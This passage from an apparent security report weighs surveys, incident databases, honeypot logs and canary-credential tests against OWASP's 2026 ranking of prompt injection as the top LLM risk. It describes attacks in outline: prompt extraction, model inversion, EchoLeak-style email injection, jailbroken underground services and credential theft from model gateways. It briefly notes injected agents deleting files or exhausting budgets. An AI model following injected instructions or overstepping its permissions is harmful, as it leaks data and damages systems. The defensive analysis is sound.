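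Hindsight may also have raised the 92%. A company that has just investigated a breach knows which controls failed and is unlikely to call them proper, while a company with the same controls and no AI breach has had less reason to examine them.

The sample also leaves out companies that avoided a breach, so the 31% and 4% are not a company's chances of suffering an AI breach in a given year. Leaving those companies out can also hide the benefit of strong security. For example, if 1,000 companies have weak security, 30 might suffer an AI breach in one year and 70 a breach of another kind. If strong security halves both numbers at another 1,000 companies, 15 suffer an AI breach and 35 another kind. AI breaches make up 30% of the total in both groups, so a survey of breached companies would show no benefit from strong security, even though it halved the risk of an AI breach.

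This example shows that the survey could also understate the value of access controls, and it might do so in other ways. Companies that don't use AI have no access controls for it and can't have an AI breach, so any in the sample lower the breach rate for the group without controls. Companies that keep no records of who uses their models also lower it, because they may never discover a breach.

IBM's data do not show that the missing controls caused the breaches. Yet Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes IBM as blaming "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication" in its 2026 report. A gap that most breached organisations share may have let the attacker in, made the damage worse or had no effect. Multifactor authentication would not stop an assistant from reading an email with hidden instructions, though tighter permissions could limit which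 documents it could then send out.

IBM also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) shows the findings above links to IBM products for controlling the identities and access rights of AI agents. Ponemon collects the data, which offers some protection against bias, but IBM analyses it and chooses the headline figures.

It is still plausible that missing access controls make AI breaches more likely. The open model servers and METR's exposed dashboard show how an intruder can get in when a login is missing or broken. The 92% figure is much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

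### Why model inversion ranks so high

In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its private training data. Suppose a face-recognition model returns a confidence score for each employee of a company. An attacker could submit a blurred image, try many small changes and keep those that raise the score for one employee. After enough queries, the image may resemble that person's face. Evasion attacks that rely only on queries use a similar search, but their goal is to get a wrong answer from the model rather than to recover an image.

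Model inversion would be hard for an owner to notice because the queries can look like normal use, the training data stays in place, and the model keeps working. To confirm an attack, the owner would have to find the queries in the logs and show that they revealed real training records, or learn about it from the attacker. It is therefore surprising that about 19 organisations in the 2025 survey reported model inversion, more than reported prompt injection.

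IBM's 2026 article defines model inversion as inferring or reconstructing sensitive training data from a model's outputs, but the survey's respondents may have understood the term more loosely. A chatbot can reveal customer records that weren't in its training data, because it has access to a database, because it fetched a document that contains them, or because another user's conversation has leaked. A finance manager could see any of these as an attack that got private data out of a model, and model inversion is the closest match among the five types in the 2025 breakdown.

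The 2026 report also describes inversion loosely. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), it groups inversion with prompt injection as "behavioral attacks" that "undermine how AI models reason and respond". Prompt injection does this, but inversion, as IBM defines it, doesn't change the model's behaviour. The description would fit an attacker who gets a chatbot to reveal confidential information through conversation, but that is closer to prompt injection or a jailbreak than to inversion.

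The sample may also overrepresent inversion. The survey covers events that put records at risk, and inversion does so by definition because it reconstructs private data. A company would not normally enter the sample because of a jailbreak that only produced forbidden text or a stolen key used for role play.

Follow-up questions would help separate these explanations. When Grosse and colleagues asked such questions in their survey of practitioners, most of the reported circumventions turned out to be ordinary security incidents or too vague to classify. IBM's percentages would be more convincing if IBM published a similar check. Without one, the 24% is better read as the share of organisations that believed someone had got private data out through an AI system.

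IBM also ranks model inversion as the most expensive type of AI incident in 2026, at an average of $6.07 million, compared with $5.89 million for prompt injection. These averages probably cover few organisations. If 24% of the AI breaches in 2026 again involved inversion, the inversion average would come from about 30 organisations, and a single breach that cost $30 million more than expected would raise it by $1 million. Breaches in the United States cost $11.5 million on average, so a few more American victims in one group could also reverse the order.

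### Incidents that a data-breach survey leaves out

The 2026 survey includes only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records. This range and IBM's definition of a breach would exclude many of the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Incident | Would it count in the survey? |
|---|---|
| The theft of METR's API key | Probably not, since METR found no sign that the attackers reached confidential data |
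| The OpenCode Console breach | Possibly, because the keys were confidential, but only if enough of them were exposed |
| Strangers running prompts on an open Ollama server | Only if they could also reach stored records |
| Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Probably not, since the provider sends out answers and loses no stored records |
| A prompt that keeps a server busy until it fails | No |
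| An email that makes an assistant send out one contract | Probably not, because the breach is too small |

The survey misses the $600,000 theft from METR because nobody lost enough confidential data, and it misses the theft of a single valuable contract because the number of records stolen is a poor measure of their value. A company that had a separate, larger data breach in the same year could be in the sample and mention either incident, but only by chance.

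The kind of organisation sampled also matters. IBM believes that its sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes, so it is unlikely to include many of the hobbyists and small start-ups who probably run many of the open model servers. They may be the easiest to attack, and they are also the least likely to have someone who can tell a researcher what happened.

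### Public collections of cases

Public case collections can include incidents in which no records leaked, but their contents depend on who decides to publish. Many countries require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. A company that has lost only computing time usually doesn't have to notify anyone, and may prefer to pay the bill quietly. METR chose to publish its account. Security companies describe attacks they have found and sell protection against, and researchers describe those they have carried out themselves.

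In September 2025, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue held 33 case studies, which included both real attacks and demonstrations by researchers. Counting them by attack type would therefore not show how often criminals use each type. For example, a count of evasion cases would give the Chinese tax fraud, which had real victims, the same weight as the flaws that outsiders found in Cylance's and Proofpoint's products.

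With only 33 cases in MITRE's catalogue, each makes up 3% of the total. If researchers published four new demonstrations of prompt injection and MITRE added them all, the share of prompt injection would rise even if no criminal had changed tactics. Case counts are also a poor measure of frequency because the case studies are meant to illustrate methods. One case can represent a theft that has happened to thousands of account holders, since defenders would learn nothing new from another identical theft.

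The AI Incident Database is much larger, but it collects reports of harm involving AI systems, most of which had no attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for evasion and adversarial machine learning in August 2022, and their searches matched no more than 0.5% of its reports.

That figure is four years old, and it depends heavily on the wording of the reports. Most are news articles, and a journalist is more likely to write that someone "tricked" a system than to call it an evasion attack. A search for the same technical terms would also miss the Mexican developers' $82,000 Gemini bill, which news coverage described as a case of a stolen key. To count attack types properly, an analyst would have to read each report, decide whether an attacker was involved, and combine articles about the same event so that each attack is counted once.

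Anyone who read the reports would still have to decide how to classify incidents that fit several types, such as the theft of METR's key. A collection that recorded the entry point, method and damage separately could count such an incident once and still show all three.

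## What do decoy servers and bait credentials record?

A honeypot, or decoy server, records attacks as they happen, so its results don't depend on victims noticing attacks and reporting them in a survey. The decoys that researchers put online in 2025 and 2026 mostly recorded programs looking for models that anyone could use. Far fewer visitors tried to break into the machine or tamper with a model. A canary credential is a fake key that no legitimate user would use, so any use of it reveals a leak. In 2026, such keys exposed thefts inside companies that host models, which an open decoy server could not have detected.

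### A server with no model behind it

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes Ollure, a decoy that imitates an Ollama server that requires no login. Ollure has no legitimate users and nobody advertises it, so every request comes from someone who went looking for such servers. It logs the caller's network address, the program the caller claims to be using, and the text of the request.

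Ollure contains no language model. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, also left a model out of their decoy, because a real one is expensive to run and strangers could misuse it. Ollure's simpler version gives fixed replies. The more complex one keeps track of each caller's session, does basic sums and repeats words on request. Both versions wait before answering, as a real server would. A caller who switches to a model that is not in memory waits more than 50 seconds.

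A decoy records only the start of an attack, because a visitor who gets a useless answer will probably leave. The log can't show whether that person wanted to resell the model, chat with it or use it to attack someone else.

### Ollure's 84 days

Elzer and colleagues ran a copy of each version of the decoy in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and another on a university network from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

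| What the caller wanted | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To learn which models or software version the server had | 230,841 | 79.36% |
| To run a model | 56,063 | 19.27% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.37% |

Attempts to run a model came from at least 1,013 addresses, or 36% of the total, but download requests came from only 45. A single decoy received 3,593 of the 3,832 download requests.

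A few addresses sent much of the traffic. The average was about 104 requests per address, but the median at each decoy was only two or three. One address sent 63,690 requests to the simpler decoy in Frankfurt, which was 41% of that decoy's traffic and 22% of all traffic in the study. The total number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers.

The number of addresses is also a poor count of attackers, because one person can rent many addresses and several people can share one. The number of addresses also depends on the number of decoys. About 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four, so a fifth decoy would probably have added hundreds more.

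### Sums, greetings and 19 forbidden requests

Most of the prompts were tests. The main categories were as follows:

| Prompt | Requests |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 |
| Repeating a word or number | 5,687 |
| Questions about the model or the system it runs on | 4,148 |
| Greetings | 2,988 |
| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 |
| Reversing a string of letters | 1,536 |
| Forbidden content | 19 |

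A correct answer to a sum indicates a working model at the address. Reversing random letters is a stricter test, because nobody can prepare the answer in advance. That test would probably have exposed Ollure, whose rules covered only sums and repetition.

Only about one prompt in 2,900 asked for forbidden content, such as instructions for making methamphetamine. This is weak evidence that few people want such content, because anyone who did would probably test the server first and leave when it failed the test. In 501 of the download requests, callers asked for "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has altered so that the models don't refuse.

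Two smaller groups of requests suggest a financial motive. Ollama can pass prompts on to larger models in the cloud, and 9,621 requests were attempts to run one of these models. The owner of a real server could have been billed for these requests as well as losing computing time. Another 172 requests contained a system prompt telling the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, both more capable models. A reseller could use such a prompt to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, but someone could also use it to test whether the model follows instructions.

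### Attempts to do more than use the model

Elzer and colleagues also recorded rarer attempts to break into the server, tamper with its models or overload it:

- Path traversal gives the server a file path where it expects a model name, so that it opens a file outside its own folder. In 55 download requests, the paths led to files such as cloud credentials, private login keys and the machine's password file.
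- Server-side request forgery makes the server contact an address that the attacker can't reach directly. Some requests pointed to the internal service from which a cloud machine gets its own credentials.
- Some requests to create a model contained code that would have installed a cryptocurrency miner.
- Resource-exhaustion attempts used very long inputs or tried to make the model write without end.
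- Prompt injections tried to extract the system prompt, earlier conversations or passwords. Other prompts tried to make the model read and write files.

The resource-exhaustion attempts matter because they show that somebody outside a laboratory is trying crafted prompts of this kind, whereas the other evidence comes from experiments. Ollure had no model to overload, so we can't tell whether the attempts would have worked.

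Some callers wanted to change what the next user would see. In 27 requests they tried to add a message asking for a Bitcoin donation, and in 29 they tried to create a model under the name of an existing official one. Five requests set up a character called Drakonchik, "little dragon" in Russian, meant to recruit students for a research group.

One source tried many of these methods in a row and put reference numbers for software flaws into its model names. Some of those numbers don't exist or belong to unrelated flaws. The sequence looks like the output of an automated testing tool. Elzer and colleagues treat it as an attack, but a security researcher checking the internet for vulnerable servers might send similar requests.

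They also report attempts to exploit nine of the ten risks on OWASP's 2026 list. This shows how varied the attempts were, but a single request is enough for a risk to be counted, so the figure is little help in judging which attacks are common.

### Other decoys and sensor networks

Two other academic decoys ran for shorter periods. HIVE-AI, by Yáñez and Tobón, imitated five kinds of AI service, according to Elzer and colleagues. Hammouchi and Lenzini's InferD imitated 14.

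| Decoy | Sites | Days | Requests | Addresses | Requests per decoy per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollure | 4 | 84 | 290,887 | 2,793 | 866 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 | 20 | 16,682 | 1,229 | 834 |
| InferD | 1 | 56 | 24,192 | 2,342 | 432 |

The last column can't show which type of service attracts more attacks, or whether attacks are becoming more common. Ollure's four decoys imitated the same program during the same weeks, but the requests they received ranged from 244 to 1,859 a day. That range is wider than the difference between the three studies.

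The studies agree more about what visitors do. At InferD, 64% of the requests asked for the list of models or the server's front page, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. InferD also recorded a more serious attack, in which three addresses sent 601 requests to its imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards prompts to many model providers. Each request contained a program that would have searched the machine for about 80 kinds of password and key, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that gateways are attractive targets because they can hold the keys for every provider they use.

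The program was designed to use the server's normal reply to send back what it found, so a company that watches only for unexpected outgoing connections would miss the theft. A larger version arrived from a different network three days later, so someone was still developing it. Requests from all three addresses gave the same unusual name for the program sending them. The addresses may belong to one attacker, or several attackers may have used the same tool.

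Commercial sensor networks cover more of the internet. GreyNoise, a security company that runs one, recorded over 91,000 attack sessions against AI decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Plurilock's *Your LLM Infrastructure Is Already on Attacker Target Lists*. Enterprise Security Tech reports that two addresses produced more than 80,000 of these sessions in the 11 days from 28 December. They sent bland questions to more than 70 model endpoints. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that the prompt "hi" appeared 32,716 times, and IT Brew (2026) reports about 27,000 prompts asking how many states the United States has.

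Those two addresses were probably malicious, since GreyNoise had already linked them to the exploitation of more than 200 software flaws. According to Plurilock, whoever was using them was probably looking for badly configured proxies that give strangers access to commercial models. The decoys that detected Operation Bizarre Bazaar recorded the same kind of search. GreyNoise's total also includes a series of server-side request forgeries that researchers or bug hunters may have carried out.

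CyberDesserts (2026) reported similar results from a much smaller test in *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure*. It ran a decoy for 72 hours in May and found organised scanning and credential harvesting, but concluded that attacks specific to AI were still at an early stage.

### Attacks that an open decoy misses

Much of this traffic may be harmless. A request for a list of models looks the same whether Shodan, a researcher or a thief sends it. Hammouchi and Lenzini recognised a substantial share of their visitors as known scanning services. Elzer and colleagues warn against counting all general traffic to a public server as malicious, so the 79% of requests that were only for information is an upper limit on reconnaissance by attackers.

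Open decoys also favour access-control attacks by design. Anyone scanning for free computing will find them and can get in without a password. Someone trying to copy a model by training on its answers needs good answers, which a decoy without a model can't give. Someone who wants a particular company's contracts has no reason to visit an anonymous server. The results therefore can't show whether access-control attacks are more common than prompt injection across all deployed models.

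Indirect prompt injection is the clearest gap in what decoys record. Elzer and colleagues saw none, but Ollure doesn't open emails or read web pages, so it could not have received any. In 90 days, Wiz's decoys, which have a different design, recorded "blind" prompt injection against agent software. In security, "blind" usually means that the attacker can't see the result. Even these decoys would miss an instruction hidden in a document that a real employee gives to an assistant.

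Decoys can also miss the use of stolen keys. InferD had its own planted keys, but nobody used them in eight weeks. Hammouchi and Lenzini explain that a passive decoy records the use of a key only after the key has begun to circulate among thieves. Planted keys therefore have to be put where thieves already look.

### Keys that thieves did find

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a group of decoys from which thieves could take files. Over six days, six rented machines took 53 canary AWS credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried the credential on the cheapest model in Bedrock. The machines presented themselves as "GrokBot", apparently to pass for a crawler run by an AI company. An owner who checks for leaked keys once a day would be far too late.

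The largest test of this kind put the bait inside prompts. From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. The team sent each secret only once, to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so if someone later used it, Moore knew which request had leaked and which provider had received it.

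Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports breaches at three hosting providers, companies that run models for other people. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them. If surveyed in October, they would have reported no attacks.

In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours and used them for tens of thousands of calls to AWS. According to UA.News, they looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on models in Bedrock and tried to add their own users so they could return. Free use of a model was among the first things they tried, as it was for the thieves who took the keys hrbrmstr planted. Some of the stolen requests had never reached a model,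 because the provider had rejected them. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data as it entered the provider's system.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Moore's team sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and checked which routes led to someone using the bait credentials. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some of these prompts reached people who later used the credentials.

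Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory also opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, a setting meant to prevent storage. Links were also opened from prompts sent through some American hosts that resold the laboratory's models.

A used key is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than an opened link, because nobody has an innocent reason to log in to AWS with a key found in a customer's prompt. An opened link shows that the prompt reached a system that follows links, which could be an automated check. But one of the links turned up in an internal company chat in China, which is harder to explain as automatic processing.

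### What the hosting companies said

Many of the prompts went through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to outside hosts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. The company removed three hosts, notified customers who might be affected and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints. Some of those endpoints lost the label only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of leaks.

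OpenRouter did not name the hosts it removed, but it linked to statements by three companies. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies the same three as the hosts that were removed and summarises their explanations:

| Company | Explanation | Period affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | June and July |
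| Phala | An attacker took over a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |

A fourth host, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models while it tested its security. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* disputes that the three dropped providers' identities are public, saying neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them.

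The three companies in the table are also not necessarily the three breached hosts in Moore's report. Novita describes a routing mistake rather than an intrusion. Phala's dates overlap with the largest breach, but that doesn't prove Phala was the host. If the explanations are accurate, one leak began with an exposed credential, one with a compromised server and one with a configuration error, and none required deceiving a model.

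The three breached hosts do not give a breach rate, because Dragos chose which services to test. More of those services may have been breached, since a canary key raises an alarm only when somebody uses it. Suppose a thief tries each stolen key with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. A breach that exposes 20 canary keys then has an 88% chance of setting off at least one alarm, but a breach that exposes two has only a 19% chance. Small or selective thefts can therefore go undetected even with two million prompts. OpenRouter is adapting the method to test its hosts continuously, which could produce a breach rate if it also publishes how many hosts it tests.

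## Why do experts rank prompt injection first when recorded incidents are few?

OWASP (2026) ranked prompt injection first in the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, published in August, as it had in both earlier editions. Yet prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says this is because defenders stop most of these attacks. That may be partly true, but OWASP's category definitions suggest another reason, that many injections are recorded under the harm they caused, such as a data leak, rather than as injections.

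### A vote and 6,639 records

The first two editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the third, hundreds of practitioners voted again, and the project's leaders also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records and that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort.

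The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for a quarter. The leaders did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the practitioners' votes, but they gave the data enough weight to move a risk up or down where it differed widely from the vote.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Input that changes a model's behaviour against the developer's intentions |
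| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Confidential data reaching someone not entitled to it |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | A model with more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Compromised models, data or software from outside suppliers |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Tampering with training data, fine-tuning or stored documents |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Unlimited use that causes outages, high bills or model theft |
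| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Wrong answers that people or programs rely on |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage in 2025) | 7 | 8 | Leaks of instructions and other text that users should not see |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Flaws in how an application searches its stored documents |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

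Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, by four places, and improper output handling fell furthest, by five. A fall doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because a risk also drops when others overtake it. Advait Patel, who created one of OWASP's tools, told ReversingLabs that improper output handling fell for this reason.

The OWASP list is a poor guide to how prompt injection compares with other attacks on deployed models, because it puts most of those attacks under one heading. The 2023 edition had separate entries for model theft and denial of service. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, describes how both became part of unbounded consumption. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a passage from the 2026 version of that entry that also mentions stolen credentials as a way to run up someone's costs. The entry, ranked sixth, therefore covers at least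 three attacks that require different skills and harm different people. The list has no entry for evasion of classifiers.

### How the votes and incidents add up

The weights alone do not explain how prompt injection stayed first. Suppose it came first in the vote and eleventh among the incidents, while sensitive information disclosure came second in both. Averaging the positions with OWASP's weights would give prompt injection

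0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

and disclosure 2, so disclosure would top the list.

Prompt injection could still rank first if OWASP averaged scores instead of positions and voters preferred it by a wide margin. With both scores on the same scale, its lead in the vote would need to exceed a third of its deficit in the incident data. ReversingLabs reports that the weighted balance decided every final place, which implies a lead of that size. Invicti instead attributes first place mainly to OWASP's argument about defenders, which would mean the project's leaders allowed for the low incident count.

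That count may still be in the hundreds. At least ten headings had as many records as prompt injection or more, so if each record went under only one heading, prompt injection had at most 6,639 ÷ 11, or about 603. The true number is probably much lower, because a few headings usually take most of the records. But the classifiers left 1,075 records unsorted, enough to change the order if many of them involved prompt injection.

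Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, with the widest gap on the list. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it is near the top in the incident data. A count of incidents can't show which failures were expensive, so it doesn't support the conclusion in Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The count gives the theft of a customer database the same weight as Invicti's example of an engineer who wastes three hours looking for a nonexistent software flaw reported by an assistant.

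Accounts of the list differ on where the expert vote and the recorded incidents agree most closely. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, who says it is on excessive agency. Invicti claims it is on both excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. The evidence from OWASP's document favours disclosure. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the document describes a close match between perception and incidents for that entry, and Respan says OWASP has the most confidence in it. For excessive agency, the vote and the incidents both supported a higher place than in 2025, so they agreed on the direction of the change.

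By contrast, practitioners drove the rise of unbounded consumption in the ranking, according to Mend.io, as companies began to see the costs on their invoices. The rise is therefore weak evidence that such attacks have become more common. Some of the bills may not involve an attacker. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off hundreds of operations, and that an agent caught in a loop can exhaust a budget on its own.

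### What an "incident" can be

A vulnerability database lists software flaws, many of which researchers found before any criminal did. EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot, would merit an entry even though Microsoft knew of no affected customers. It would also need only one entry, however many companies criminals attacked with it.

A separate public collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, uses the word "incident" broadly. It includes real attacks, but also published vulnerabilities, laboratory demonstrations, reproducible test results, and one entry for each type of attack that two popular testing tools can try. Its compilers label entries with categories such as real-world, research and red-team, so users can filter out those that had no victim.

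OWASP's mix of sources also affects the order. Databases of AI harm contain many failures that involved no attacker, whereas vulnerability databases mostly contain flaws that somebody could exploit. If, hypothetically, 40% of the records in a harm database concerned misinformation, taking 3,000 records from it instead of 1,000 would raise the misinformation count from 400 to 1,200. Misinformation could then move up several places even though the actual incidents had not changed.

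### Do defenders stop most injections?

OWASP argues that few clean exploits reach a public database because teams fight injection so hard, which it calls a "defense effect". This is possible, but three different situations would produce the same number of records. In these invented cases, a success is recorded only if someone notices it, publishes it and identifies it as an injection.

| Situation | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successes | Share recorded as injections | Records |
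|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Few attackers | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Poor records | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

The first row is the only one in which low counts mean the defences are working, as Invicti says they do. Finding out which row applies would require the number of blocked attempts, which companies that screen their assistants' email could supply.

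Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits badly with the first row. If he is right, better models can't be the main reason for the low count, although permissions and filters around the models might still be. In public tests, about a fifth of attacks on some current models also succeed within 15 attempts, so companies that use these models depend heavily on the permissions and filters.

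Sensitive information disclosure also fits poorly with OWASP's argument. Companies work hard to prevent data leaks, yet leaks appear often in the incident data. The comparison is not quite fair, because many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data and no comparable duty exists for an injection that only hid an email. But this difference suggests that the gap is due to reporting rather than defence.

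### Missing traces and overlapping headings

Injections are hard to notice, and they are harder to trace when an assistant has long-term memory. Respan notes that an injection saved in that memory can affect every later session that reads from it. An employee might open a malicious document in March and get altered answers in June. An investigator who looks only at the June conversation would find a strange reply to an ordinary question. The same delay occurs if the attacker's text ends up in a company's document store.

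This explanation is plausible but hard to test from incident records, because attacks that nobody notices aren't recorded. It would be better to test it by searching stored emails, documents and agent logs for instructions addressed to a model, then checking what the agent did after reading them. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections meant to steal data in their large search of public web pages, but that search did not cover private mailboxes, which hold the messages most likely to target a company.

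An investigator who does find the injection may still file it under something else. EchoLeak fits at least three of OWASP's headings:

- It was a prompt injection, because the email contained instructions for the model.
- It was sensitive information disclosure, because internal data could leave the company.
- It was improper output handling, which in the 2026 edition covers software that automatically loads an image or link the model has written.

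The definitions make such overlaps unavoidable. Excessive agency covers damaging actions regardless of why the model misbehaved, so an injected command that makes an agent delete files counts as both excessive agency and prompt injection. An SC Media article produced with OWASP notes that the risks increasingly overlap. Some respondents to IBM's survey of breached organisations may likewise have chosen "model inversion" to report an injection that exposed data.

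Filing injections under their outcome could greatly lower prompt injection's rank. Suppose 1,500 of the 6,639 records involved an injection, and the classifiers filed 1,000 of those under the outcome. Prompt injection would have played a part in nearly a quarter of all incidents, but with only 500 records filed as prompt injection, it could still rank eleventh.

Incidents can also be wrongly counted as prompt injection. Cohen and Fogel classified the Bizarre Bazaar campaign, which resold access to other people's models, partly under prompt injection because OWASP's 2025 list had no better heading. A project with hundreds of contributors could, with modest effort, read a random sample of 200 records filed under disclosure and excessive agency. This would show what share involved an injection, to within about seven percentage points.

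OWASP's prompt injection category also now includes newer methods, such as instructions hidden in images and audio. The incident count must have used more than ten categories, since at least one fell outside its top ten. If it counted any of these newer methods separately, that is another reason its total for prompt injection was too low.

### A flaw without a fix

Practitioners may rank prompt injection first because they can't get rid of it. Wilson now compares it to death and taxes, though he recalled that when the list first appeared, people thought it was like SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid.

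Giving more weight to a flaw that will still be there next year makes sense, but voters did not do so consistently. They placed misinformation near the bottom, although nobody can stop language models from making mistakes either. Hidden context exposure is only eighth, even though OWASP tells developers to assume that users can discover a model's hidden instructions.

Misinformation differs from the other risks because it needs no attacker. Mend.io thinks that security professionals pay most attention to attacker-driven risks, which would explain their low vote for misinformation. Hidden context exposure involves an attacker, but OWASP treats it mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. Prompt injection can start a chain of events in which a planted instruction leads to a leak or a deleted database. Voters who think about how an attack begins will therefore rank it high, while a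 record organised by outcome will contain few cases under that name, so the ranking and the record can both be accurate.

Voters may also rank prompt injection first because they are used to seeing it there. They knew the earlier lists, and it was first in all of them. Showing half of the voters the old ranking before they vote, and the other half only after, would reveal how much this familiarity affects their votes.

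### New agents and easier targets

Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory and access to files were the norm. An injection that makes an agent send out files is more likely to be recorded in an incident database than one that makes a chatbot write something embarrassing. On this view, voters ranked prompt injection first because of harm they expect but that has not yet had time to appear in the records.

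However, lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because agents have been in use long enough for excessive agency to rank high in the incident data. Injections may take longer to appear partly because criminals need time to learn which agents are worth attacking and how to profit from them, while an agent can make a mistake on its first day. The incidents recorded under excessive agency probably also include some injections of agents.

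Attackers may have had little reason to learn prompt injection. Someone who wants free use of a model can look for an exposed key or an open server, as the thieves and scanners described earlier did. Someone who wants a company's documents can phish an employee instead of attacking the company's assistant. Attacks on classifiers also seem to rely mostly on crude tricks, so most criminals may be leaving sophisticated injections to researchers for now.

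Criminals do use crafted prompts where they can sell the result. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of 212 malicious services on underground markets, which were built either on public language models using jailbreak prompts or on models without safeguards. If a customer used such a service to write phishing emails, the victim would report phishing without knowing that a jailbreak was involved. Jailbreaks can therefore be common but rarely recorded. However, the study provides little evidence about injections aimed at other people's assistants.

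### What researchers study

Published research has a similar emphasis to the vote. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 53 (44.2%) concern whether a model behaves as its developer and operator intend. Only 16 (13.3%) concern three other goals combined: service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability. Service integrity means that customers get the model they pay for and an accurate bill. Accountability includes being able to trace a text to the model that generated it.

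The real imbalance is probably larger, because Zhou and colleagues included only a sample of the research on behaviour but tried to cover all the research on the other goals, with extra searches for work on service integrity and availability. The sample consisted of representative studies that had appeared at leading conferences, been widely adopted by benchmarks, or introduced a new kind of attack.

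Feasibility doesn't explain the order either. Of the 25 attack classes in their review, 22 have been tested on a production service in at least one study. The exceptions are working out whether a particular text was in the training data, getting an application to reveal its stored documents, and stealing or forging the watermark that identifies machine-written text. An attack can be both feasible and cheap without ranking first. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. OWASP covers this kind of attack under data and model poisoning, which it ranks fifth.

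Research may influence the vote, since practitioners read about the attacks that researchers publish. But it can't be the only influence, because unbounded consumption rose further than any other risk even though researchers write little about availability and cost. Practitioners seem to have ranked it higher because of the bills it causes.

A problem can also be widespread even if few people study it. In mid-2024, researchers checked 31 endpoints from nine commercial providers of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's released weights, perhaps because some providers ran compressed versions to save money. Customers can't detect this from individual answers, so it would rarely appear in an incident database.

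### Choosing defences while the reasons are uncertain

Companies can protect themselves without knowing which explanation is right. OWASP's main advice is to assume that a model will be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks. In an example that Dave Hayes of the login-software company FusionAuth gave ReversingLabs, a deceived agent can reach only one record instead of the whole database. This limit works equally well if the agent makes a mistake, so it reduces harm from both prompt injection and some of the errors common in the incident data, though it does not help when a person believes a wrong answer.

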